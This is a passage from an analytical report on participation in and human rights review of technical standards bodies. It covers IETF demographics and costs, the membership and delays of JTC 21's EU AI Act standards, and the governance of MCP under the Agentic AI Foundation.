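The survey and the attendance records both show that North Americans and Europeans dominate the IETF. Their figures differ partly because the attendance records cover almost 40 years, and Americans made up a larger share of the IETF in its early years. That can't explain why Asia's share is lower in the survey. Asian attendance has risen steadily, so Asia's current share is probably above its long-run average of 16.7%, yet only 11.2% of survey respondents were in Asia. The survey therefore probably undercounts Asian participants.

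Women were 9.3% of respondents and men 80.6%. Among regular participants, the share of women rose from 5.42% in 2024 to 9.82% in 2025. Such a large change in one year may partly reflect who chose to answer. Women in the survey were more than twice as likely as men to be first-time participants, which could mean that more women are joining, that fewer stay, or both. In the previous year's IETF survey, women were less likely than men to feel part of the community or to feel that others treated them equally. This fits Cath's account of the IETF's confrontational culture.

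The IETF's figures on where participants work are less consistent. Its yearly snapshot puts 53.3% of respondents in business, while the survey summary describes 63.65% of the community as corporate employees. The snapshot also lists 22.2% in academia, 9.2% in civil society and 8.3% in government.

The share of participants who could carry out a human rights review is likely to be much smaller than the 9.2% of respondents who chose "civil society". That share of the 8,590 participants would be about 790 people, but HRPC had only about 75 active participants in its early years, and only about a third of them came from rights organisations. Many of the "civil society" respondents may work for technical non-profits, such as those that manage internet addresses.

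IETF participants are supposed to speak for themselves, not for their employers. For four years running, survey respondents have rated the statement that they do so lower than any other statement about working groups. They gave a much higher rating to the statement that groups decide by rough consensus. Both ratings could be accurate, since a chair can judge consensus fairly among people who are mostly defending their employers' interests.

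### Remote attendance and the time it takes

About 43% of IETF meeting registrations in 2025 were remote. The IETF (2026) charged at least $270 to attend the Vienna meeting remotely for a week but did not limit the number of fee waivers, so the fee need not stop anyone from watching the meeting and speaking in it.

Remote attendees may still have less influence. Andrade, Braga and colleagues (2018), in *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF*, matched attendance lists to documents for seven meetings between 2015 and 2017. For most of those meetings, in-person attendees produced about twice as many drafts and RFCs per person as remote attendees. Employers are more likely to pay for the trip if someone already has a draft to present, so this difference does not show that travelling makes people more productive. Remote meetings have also become much more common since then.

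Distance still affects who attends in person. Silva and colleagues found that attendance from each of Europe, Asia, Oceania and Latin America first peaked when the IETF met there. Latin America's first peak came in 2016, at the Buenos Aires meeting. Remote access helped in some countries, such as Argentina and Peru, where more people have attended remotely than in person. But most countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have had fewer than five recorded participants in the IETF's history.

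Time is a more widespread problem than fees. Survey respondents of every type named the time needed to read emails and documents as their main obstacle. Participants sent 143,903 messages to IETF lists in 2025, or about 394 a day. Spending 30 seconds on each would take more than three hours a day. Nobody has to read them all, but a reviewer looking for privacy problems across 138 working groups can't know in advance which messages matter.

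### Who writes the drafts

A small group writes many of the IETF's drafts. In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues (2022) used public emails and lists of co-authors to study influence in the IETF. They reported that the most influential tenth of mailing-list participants wrote 32–42% of all drafts each year between 2010 and 2019.

Khare and colleagues measured how influential people were using a network in which two people are connected if one has replied to the other on a public list. They ranked people by betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose Ana works only on routing and Chen only on security, and they have never exchanged emails, but both have corresponded with Ben. The shortest path from Ana to Chen goes through Ben, which raises his score. Sending Ben more emails would not raise Ana's score, because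 they are already connected.

The 32–42% figure therefore describes well-connected people, not the most prolific authors. If Khare and colleagues had ranked the same people by how many drafts they wrote, the top tenth's share would have been at least as large. The email ranking does not show that anyone changed a colleague's mind, but it does identify people with an advantage in getting work through the process. Of those who became working group chairs, 87.5% had been in the top fifth of the ranking the year before.

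Newcomers can't easily join this core. People who reached the top tenth stayed there for at least six or seven years on average, and reaching it took longer as time went on. Many also worked for the same few companies. In a separate ranking based on co-authorship, about 253 of the 915 people in the top fifth of authors in 2015–2019 (28%) worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper, which all make network equipment.

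Khare and colleagues also tested whether an author's connections predicted whether a working group would adopt a draft. Given one adopted draft and one that was not, a model using only the authors' centrality would rank the adopted one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Drafts with a Cisco author were also more likely to be adopted. Well-connected authors may get better treatment, or they may have more experience of what working groups want, and these explanations cannot be separated using the study's results.

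*Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) covers 73,764 people from 2001 to 2023. The range of organisations taking part grew at first, then levelled off or fell, while affiliations shifted from North America towards Europe and Asia. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues report that the number of participants fell but participation remained about as concentrated as before. They knew the employers of only 40.8% of the people, so their findings about organisations are less certain.

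### The yearly cost of one expert

Suppose a human rights organisation wanted one employee to take part regularly in the IETF in 2026 and attend all three meetings in person. The lowest weekly fee was $925 in Shenzhen, according to the IETF, and $1,140 in Vienna including tax. For San Francisco in November, this example assumes the basic fee of $950 that the IETF (2025) had proposed for meetings from July 2026. The IETF's *127 Meeting Venue and Hotels* lists a room at the San Francisco venue at $279 a night plus 17.7% tax.

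Staff time is the hardest part to estimate. In the IETF's survey, regular participants spent a median of six hours a week on IETF work. The example uses 45 weeks at that rate plus three 40-hour meeting weeks, at a cost to the employer of $60 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting fees | $925 + $1,140 + $950 | $3,015 | IETF rates; San Francisco assumed |
| San Francisco hotel | 6 nights × $328.38 | $1,970 | IETF room rate with tax |
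| Other hotels | 12 nights × $200 | $2,400 | Assumed |
| Flights | 3 × $1,000 | $3,000 | Assumed |
| Meals and local travel | 21 days × $75 | $1,575 | Assumed |
| Staff time | 390 hours × $60 | $23,400 | Weekly hours from survey; the rest assumed |
| **Total** | | **$35,360** | |

Staff time accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and meeting fees for less than a tenth. If the employee attended remotely with fee waivers, the organisation would still pay $23,400 for their work. The total also rises considerably with the hours worked. An advocate who spent 12 hours a week following several working groups would cost about $51,600.

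Following W3C as well would cost more, and the organisation would probably have to make mostly new contacts there. Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), a presentation by researchers who study standards bodies, found little overlap between the W3C and IETF communities. People who also took part in the IETF wrote only about 5% of W3C's documents.

Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper averaged about 63 people each among the most influential co-authors of 2015–2019. On the example's assumptions, supporting 60 people for a year would cost about $2.1 million. This figure is rough because these co-authors may not all have been active in the same year and engineers may cost more than $60 an hour. But a company with 60 people can send someone to every working group that affects its products, while the human rights organisation has to choose one or two.

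### Who paid for people to attend

Some advocates relied on grants. One of these, from the US government, initially helped steer HRPC towards free expression and association. Grants can affect which rights a volunteer group reviews, as well as whether anyone attends.

Other programmes paid for people from regions with few participants to attend, whether or not they worked on human rights. An Internet Society fellowship funded travel to IETF meetings from 2007 to 2019, and Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, ran its own travel grants from 2014 to 2017. Silva and colleagues found that Brazilian attendance was highest while these programmes were running. The programmes probably helped, but the Buenos Aires meeting took place in the same period, and two Brazilian universities organised groups of students and staff to attend remotely.

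CGI.br resumed funding travel in November 2025 and supported 18 of the 25 Brazilians who took part in that month's meeting in Montreal. Brazil's presence therefore depends heavily on one funder, which has stopped paying before. A gap of several years is particularly damaging in the IETF because people need years to become well connected.

Annex III organisations, the EU-funded groups that comment on European draft standards, have no vote. One of them is the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, describes collecting members' views and attending meetings as a full-time job. At $60 an hour, 48 full-time weeks would cost $115,200 before travel.

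### The count of JTC 21's members

JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, does not publish a list of its members. The best-known count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who appeared to be members:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
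| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, so the three had almost as many people as all of civil society. Consultants make it harder to tell whose interests are represented, because they do not have to name their clients publicly.

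The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They included anyone who claimed to be involved or whom others clearly described as a member, and added a few people from sources such as conference profiles. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm every name.

The Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online. Consultants have a good reason to advertise their work on AI standards, while a trade union official may not bother. The European Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list was missing at least 57 people.

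The people missing from the list could change the percentages a lot. Suppose the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 on the list. Civil society's share would be 6.5% if none of the other 57 came from it and 35% if all of them did, which is still less than the 39% already known to work for companies and consultancies. The true total was higher than 200, but civil society could outnumber industry only if nearly all the missing members came from civil society. The 9% figure is uncertain, but there is little doubt that industry had far more people.

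The Commission did not dispute that finding either. It acknowledged that industry still had a majority and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It added that clearly more civil society experts took part than in standards work for other safety laws. That may be true, but the comparison shows little, because the standards for those laws dealt mainly with health and safety, not fundamental rights.

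JTC 21's secretariat did not answer the Observatory's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke to the researchers and agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the process by noting that CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct includes transparency, but the same code forbids participants from revealing who else was in a meeting.

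The Observatory later complained about the Commission's oversight, and the complaint led to an inquiry. The European Ombudsman told the Commission's president about the complaint in a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. JTC 21 has set up a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews the ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter tells outsiders what the committees are working on, which makes it easier for them to join. A yearly count of members by employer, without names, would show whether more outsiders are joining.

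### Writing and voting on AI standards

National delegations, not individual members, vote on JTC 21's standards, and each delegation presents a position agreed by a national committee. Civil society is even scarcer on the national committees that publish their membership. The Observatory counted 4% from civil society on the French AI committee and two people out of 89 (2%) on the British one. Industry made up more than half of both, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee. These figures come from official lists, so they are more reliable than the LinkedIn count, but three countries may not represent the rest.

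Large companies can join several national committees because they have offices in several countries. An anonymous expert described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager." In the IETF, a chair who knows where everyone works can take this into account. At JTC 21 meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, according to the Observatory.

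Fewer people do the work than even the official lists suggest. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. A committee with two civil society members could therefore have none among its writers. But one capable advocate who joined the writers could have far more influence than a headcount would suggest. Civil society members of JTC 21 told the Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, though they had an interest in saying so.

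Much less is known about who takes part in SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, whose standards JTC 21 sometimes uses as a starting point. The newest participation figures the Observatory could find are from a 2004 study of ISO standards, in which companies and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. That study predates SC 42 and provides little information about AI. Evidence on who writes SC 42's standards is more recent but very limited. The Observatory found named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards relevant to JTC 21, and six of them represented companies. An advocate who joins JTC 21 may therefore be commenting on text that company employees drafted years earlier in a committee the advocate had no automatic right to attend.

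## Values review in the formal bodies writing AI standards

Advocates in JTC 21 start from a stronger position than HRPC's reviewers did. The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so nobody on the committee can argue that rights are outside its job. The dispute is over how much of that requirement ends up in the standards.

### From the AI Act to a harmonised standard

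The requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. They cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and several other subjects. Turning them into a harmonised standard normally takes seven steps:

1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request for the standards it needs. It sent the first in 2023, before the Act had passed, and a revised one in 2025.
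2. A JTC 21 working group writes a draft and answers comments from the committee's experts.
3. Commission officials check the draft.
4. The draft goes out for public enquiry, usually for about 12 weeks. National standards organisations comment and vote on it, and members of the public can comment through them.
5. The working group revises the draft.
6. The national organisations hold a formal vote.
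7. The Commission assesses the published standard. If it approves, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of compliance.

National organisations can block a draft at either vote, and the Commission can deny a finished standard legal effect by declining to cite it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it has no power over technical content as long as a standard matches the law. But seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, and drafters have good reason to listen to them because the Commission later decides whether the standard gets legal effect. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

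The Commission's assessment is close to a values review with a veto. Officials check whether a standard gives people the level of protection that the Act demands. They use a checklist written for outside consultants, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials tried it on every draft. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Late that year, the Commission asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite, according to ETUC's newsletter. HRPC's reviewers could never have forced a rewrite. However, the rewrite is weak evidence about rights, because the Commission was applying the general conditions for a harmonised standard and may have had no complaint about rights.

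Parts of the checklist are poorly suited to fundamental rights. Under the checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, and its tests should be reproducible. Two laboratories that measure how often a system misidentifies faces should get similar results. But they can't test whether a shop is justified in identifying its customers' faces, because that depends on the shop's reasons and its alternatives.

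### One finished standard and many late ones

The first standard to complete the route was EN 18286, on quality management. It covers the procedures a company needs to comply with the AI Act, from testing to record-keeping. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* (the "pr" marks a draft) that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act. The other main drafts were still in progress in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authority.

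| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry, mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
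| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The committee has repeatedly missed its own dates. In December 2025 it expected to send a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to public enquiry on 23 January. By July it had split the draft into three. A separate draft on accuracy and robustness, due in February, was missing from Luxembourg's list of major projects. The cybersecurity standard may not appear until January 2027, the publication date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The committee did publish a standard in 2026 on the skills professional AI ethicists need, but companies need guidance on testing for bias more urgently.

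Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. That may be right, but the Commission had also set a difficult task. Engineers are used to agreeing on things like file formats and have much less practice agreeing on how a company should decide whether its software treats people fairly.

### The attempt to speed up the work

CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board, which oversees their standards programme, took several exceptional measures in September and October 2025, which ETUC summarised for outsiders:

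- It postponed new JTC 21 projects that the Commission had not requested until the requested standards had been through public enquiry.
- It asked the committee to form small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts.
- It allowed a draft that passed its enquiry vote to go straight to publication without a formal vote.

Skipping the formal vote could have harmed advocates the most. If a draft passed the enquiry, the working group would address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Suppose a disability organisation pointed out during the enquiry that the prescribed test for hiring software left out people who use screen readers. The committee could agree and still publish the faulty test. Once the Commission cited the standard, companies that used the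 test would be presumed to comply until a corrected version replaced it.

The small drafting groups also favoured people who already had time for the work. Some experts raised concerns about the measures, and the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan meant to address those concerns. CEN-CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary.

The shortcut did not apply to the first standard, because the draft failed its enquiry vote. The working group had agreed on the text unanimously in October 2025, but when voting closed in January, too few countries had voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London to consider disputed responses, and the revised text went to a formal vote that closed in June, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*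 (2026) records. CEN and CENELEC published the standard the following month. The failed vote therefore gave commenters an earlier hearing than they would otherwise have had. It also shows that agreement within a working group can be a poor guide to what others think.

The working group also set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the risk management draft sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. A catalogue could have helped reviewers, because a company that has to consider each listed risk can't overlook one.

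### The postponed high-risk rules

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

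The Commission first proposed to make the dates depend on when standards and other support became available. That would have given companies a reason to delay the standards, because a committee full of their employees could have postponed their legal duties by failing to agree. The final law uses fixed dates, which remove most of this incentive. But companies have now seen one delay in the standards lead to a delay in the law, and they may expect it to happen again.

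Some people will lose protection for much longer than 16 months. A company that has already sold a type of AI system when the rules start to apply can generally keep selling that type without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore still be selling the same design to private employers in 2030. Under the original start date, the software would have had to comply from launch.

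The same law may also add to the committee's work. It calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and existing product safety laws. These new standards are supposed to build on the AI standards, most of which did not exist yet.

### Risk to people or risk to the company

The word "risk" has two meanings in standards work, and which one a draft uses matters greatly for people's rights. In product safety, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are usually those of the organisation using the guidance.

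Suppose a company sells hiring software that wrongly rejects 300 qualified people a year because it misreads gaps in their work history caused by illness. The company puts the chance of a lawsuit at 10% a year and the cost of losing at €50,000, so its expected loss is €5,000 a year. Fixing the fault would cost €20,000 a year, so a company managing only the risk to itself should leave the software alone. To manage risk to people, it would have to consider the harm to the 300 applicants first.

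JTC 21 chose to address risk to people. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that went to enquiry in May, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft takes some of its definitions from a medical device standard, in which the person at risk is the patient, not the manufacturer.

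This is a gain for advocates, because an employee of the company in the example could cite the standard to argue that the lawsuit calculation addresses the wrong question. But the draft requires providers to set their own objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The committee has thus mostly avoided the earlier worry, that an unelected body would decide how much harm people should put up with, by leaving the decision to the company that sells the product.

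A company can't pick any number it likes, because it has to record its criteria and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. This helps only where the state of the art is good. If every hiring program wrongly rejects people who have been ill, the company could argue that its own is no worse than the others. Under the Commission's checklist, the wording should also leave no room for arbitrary choices, so officials could still decide that the draft gives companies too much freedom.

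A roughly five-page annex on fundamental rights discusses how protection varies and how to set criteria for interfering with a right. The annex is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance but contains no requirements. A company could disregard it and still follow the standard if it met the requirements in the main text, which also cover fundamental rights.

That weakens the draft where product safety methods most need help. If a machine injures one worker in 10,000, a guard that cuts this to one in a million clearly reduces the risk. But a camera system that identifies everyone who enters a building interferes with privacy every time it works as intended. The company has to ask whether that interference is justified, and it can't decide this by rating likelihood and severity.

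The bias draft raises a similar question about whose point of view counts. ETUC describes the draft as addressing bias that the provider or user of a system did not intend. If a landlord orders software that marks down applicants with children, both the landlord and the developer intend the bias, so the methods in the standard might not apply. Laws against discrimination might still forbid the practice, but a family could not rely on the standard to reveal it.

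### What the committee took from ISO and IEC

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting international standards. SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, had published 44 by July 2026. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, has been available since 2023 and describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system and ruled it out, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems. JTC 21 then wrote a different standard. This is the best evidence so far that a values review can affect an AI standard, because the Commission had the power to refuse a text and used it when the text did not match a commitment to protect people.

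The decision had drawbacks. EN 18286 gained legal effect almost three years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, and the delay in the standards helped postpone the law. Companies that sell AI in Europe and elsewhere may also want to follow both standards. CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 to a separate enquiry, aiming to adopt it as a European standard with no special status under the AI Act. Customers could easily take a certificate for one standard as proof of compliance with the other, much as the IETF feared that people would mistake ETSI's eTLS for a version of TLS.

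The committee was more willing to share work on logging, or keeping records of what an AI system does. SC 42 is leading a joint logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and ETUC expected it to support at least part of the Act's record-keeping requirement if the Commission approved. Logging involves fewer arguments about values, but it still involves some, because an applicant who wants to challenge a rejection needs a record of what the system decided and why.

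### Groups with a voice but no vote

Four Annex III organisations follow JTC 21's work. They can join working groups, comment on drafts and submit a formal opinion during a ballot, but they can't vote. The EU pays most of their costs.

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant, all fields | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the group writing the risk and quality management standards |
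| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

Not all Annex III organisations are human rights advocates. The only one that leads a working group in JTC 21, which gives it much more influence than a right to comment, represents small businesses. Small firms often disagree with large ones, particularly about the cost of compliance, but they also have to pay for any protection that the standards require.

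In slides for a January 2026 seminar for committee officers, a trade union speaker described ETUC's right of opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth" (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). ETUC seldom used the right, which lets an organisation highlight its position and do little else. To affect a vote, ETUC has to persuade the 34 national standards organisations. Supplying each with one half-time expert at €60 an hour would cost nearly €2 million a year, more than five times ETUC's grant for standards work in all fields.

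Two months earlier, ITU had been much more positive in its comparative study, calling the arrangements at CEN and CENELEC a model for building human rights into standards procedures. But the staff and experts its researchers consulted may know the rules better than they know the experience of depending on them. The union that holds the right of opinion is better placed to judge whether that right works, though it also has an interest in asking for more.

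Consumer groups have been more satisfied. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomed the quality management standard as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, though it had taken part from the beginning and so had some reason to praise the result. ANEC also produced a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. The checklist is voluntary, like HRPC's guidelines, but its users can cite a law that requires this protection.

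Companies also have complaints. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were preparing for the standards. They focused particularly on start-ups and smaller firms. Such interviews can show what compliance requires of a company, but a job applicant might have different complaints about the same standard.

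Some defenders of workers' rights want standards to leave those rights alone. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, calls for more unions and civil society groups to take part in standardisation, but insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. A standard on human oversight could easily do so by accident. If it set the number of AI decisions that one employee should check in an hour, it would fix a workload that a union might have expected to negotiate.

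### The inclusiveness task group and the Fundamental Rights Agency

SBS and ETUC proposed the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. It meets monthly, and by late 2025 its newsletter had about 500 subscribers. Its main research is a spring 2025 survey, which 146 of the committee's 195 eligible participants answered.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to this survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That overstates what the survey can show, because only 146 of the 195 participants responded. Just over half of the respondents is 74 people, or 38% of all participants, and the affiliations of the 49 who did not respond are unknown. The independents may also include consultants with corporate clients. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that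 industry had a majority.

The task group has proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive, but it does not review drafts for their effects on people. Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, comes closer, because it has liaison status and works on how to build equality into the standards.

In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC also reached an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which ITU had already suggested as a partner for assessing effects on rights. The agency's lawyers know a lot about discrimination and privacy that a committee of engineers probably doesn't. But JTC 21 had finished its risk management draft in December, so any advice on that text would have come as a correction to finished work. The agency may be more useful for the bias and dataset standards, which were at an earlier stage.

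### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's decision

People can read a draft during its public enquiry, but they can't see the committee's minutes or find out who employs its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to make this information public. The Commission refused to support the idea, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing the preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude companies that make AI systems.

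Under a 2024 court ruling, the public must have free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. This helps people check whether a company has followed a standard, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to change the standard, because the drafting is over by then.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission could require more transparency from the standards bodies. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps. The decision covers only the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and the committee's working documents remain closed.

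### Reviews at other formal bodies

No other formal standards body has a review with the legal force of the Commission's. Several have begun to discuss one, and their plans are at very different stages.

| Body | Review or commitment | Status | Power over a draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Assessment of JTC 21's standards | In force | Can deny legal effect |
| ETSI | Human rights questions at three stages | Exploratory in July 2026, with pilots planned | None proposed |
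| ITU | Guidelines with 15 screening questions | Draft under discussion in July 2026 | Not settled |
| UN human rights office | Reviews, labels, training and funding | Proposed | None; it advises |
| ISO, IEC and ITU | Seoul Statement | Adopted in December 2025 | None |
| IEEE | IEEE 7000 and related standards | In force, voluntary | None; applies to products |

ETSI kept its three checkpoints small and planned to start with pilot projects, because its staff and members have little spare time. The pilots would probably cover new technologies where people already recognise a risk to rights. The board was due to consider the proposal in late 2025. In July 2026, the UN human rights office still described the process as exploratory. Once complete, the pilots could be especially informative, because the same engineers will have written standards with and without the questions.

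ITU's members asked for the comparative study in May 2025, and it went to their standardisation advisory group the following January. It found that awareness of human rights was growing across the eight organisations and bodies it covered. By July the advisory group was working on guidelines of its own. The draft guidelines have 15 questions for use before work on a standard starts, when a draft standard is available and before adoption, along with a paragraph on human rights considerations. They also include profiles of typical users, so that engineers can think about a particular person instead of an abstract right. The group took ideas from HRPC, W3C, ETSI and an existing ITU guide on accessibility.

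Governments are among ITU's members, so if ITU adopted such a review, a government that censors its citizens would have a say in any questions about censorship. Some IETF engineers objected to human rights work partly because they feared it would attract governments to the IETF.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) presented its proposals to HRPC in Vienna on 20 July 2026. OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026) lists ways to flag projects that may affect rights, label standards by the rights they involve, and pay for people to take part, especially from poorer countries. It also argues that human rights work improves standards without slowing them down, but the slides give no measurements. JTC 21, whose standards are very late, is the obvious case to check, but nobody has separated the time spent on rights from the time lost to a shortage of experts.

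ISO, IEC and ITU made the broadest commitments, in a statement at their AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. They agreed that standards writers should consider human rights throughout an AI system's life and address its social as well as technical aspects. Neither commitment specifies who will check a draft or what happens if it fails. ISO will probably find them hard to put into practice because, as ITU notes, national standards organisations set ISO's priorities and their approaches vary widely. An advocate in SC 42 can still quote the statement, which may help in the same modest way as W3C's ethical principles.

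IEEE 7000 has been in use for longer, but it is meant for people building products rather than people writing standards. It gives companies a process for identifying the values that a product affects and turning them into design requirements. ITU counts more than 100 standards in the wider series, on subjects such as algorithmic bias and transparency. IEEE also runs a certification scheme for companies that want to show they have considered ethics.

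Reviewing a product under IEEE 7000 avoids one of the main difficulties with reviewing a standard, because a company knows far more about how people will use its own hiring software than a committee can know about all hiring software. But companies choose whether to follow IEEE 7000. Those that do probably cared about ethics already, and a company that expected embarrassing findings could skip the review.

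## Values review in industry-led standards for AI

The European Commission can deny legal effect to a standard from JTC 21 that does not protect people well enough. No public authority has that power over MCP, which spread much faster. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI was supporting MCP across its products about four months after its release. When companies write a standard among themselves, they decide whether anyone reviews its effects on people and what happens to the findings.

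### Who decides what goes into MCP

With its first formal governance rules, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced a procedure that lets anyone propose a change to MCP by filing it publicly. Maintainers look through the proposals, and eight core maintainers, including two lead maintainers with extra powers, meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on them.

Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a lead maintainer can veto any decision. The leads also appoint and remove the other core maintainers, and they hold their positions for life unless they step down. The project describes lead maintainer as the founding role and has no promotion path into it. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-invented MCP, is no longer a lead. The project named Den Delimarsky as a lead in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

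Suppose some contributors wanted the lead maintainers to face an election every two years. Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, so the contributors would first have to persuade one of the two leads to put their own position at risk. The change would then need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. The two-thirds rule also gives core maintainers only limited protection against changes they dislike, because the leads can remove them.

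Other open-source projects let participants remove or elect their leaders. Bucknall and colleagues point out that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, elect a seven-member committee for two-year terms.

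The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reserves no seats for companies, a rule it says is meant to prevent "capture by any single organization". The rule stops an employer from replacing a maintainer who leaves with another of its staff. But Bucknall and colleagues found that each of MCP's leaders worked for one of the eight companies in the top membership tier of AAIF, the foundation that houses the protocol. The IETF also treats participants as individuals, and respondents to its own survey are sceptical that people set aside their employers' interests.

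### What money buys at the Agentic AI Foundation

AAIF oversees MCP and five other projects. Its governing board controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects, and its technical committee looks after the foundation's technical direction. The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers, with these fees for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Fee | Governing board | Technical committee |
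|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One seat per member | One seat per member |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat shared by all | None |
| Silver | $5,000–75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None | None |

Platinum membership in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) costs $350,000, but no places are open today. AAIF's charter limits the tier to eight members, and the same eight have filled it since the foundation's launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the foundation's *Governing Board*, the chair comes from AWS and the treasurer from Google, while an engineer from Shopify represents the gold members.

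A human rights organisation could join as an associate for free. It could take part in the foundation's activities and propose a new working group, but not vote. The Annex III organisations in JTC 21 can't vote either, but they can at least file a formal opinion.

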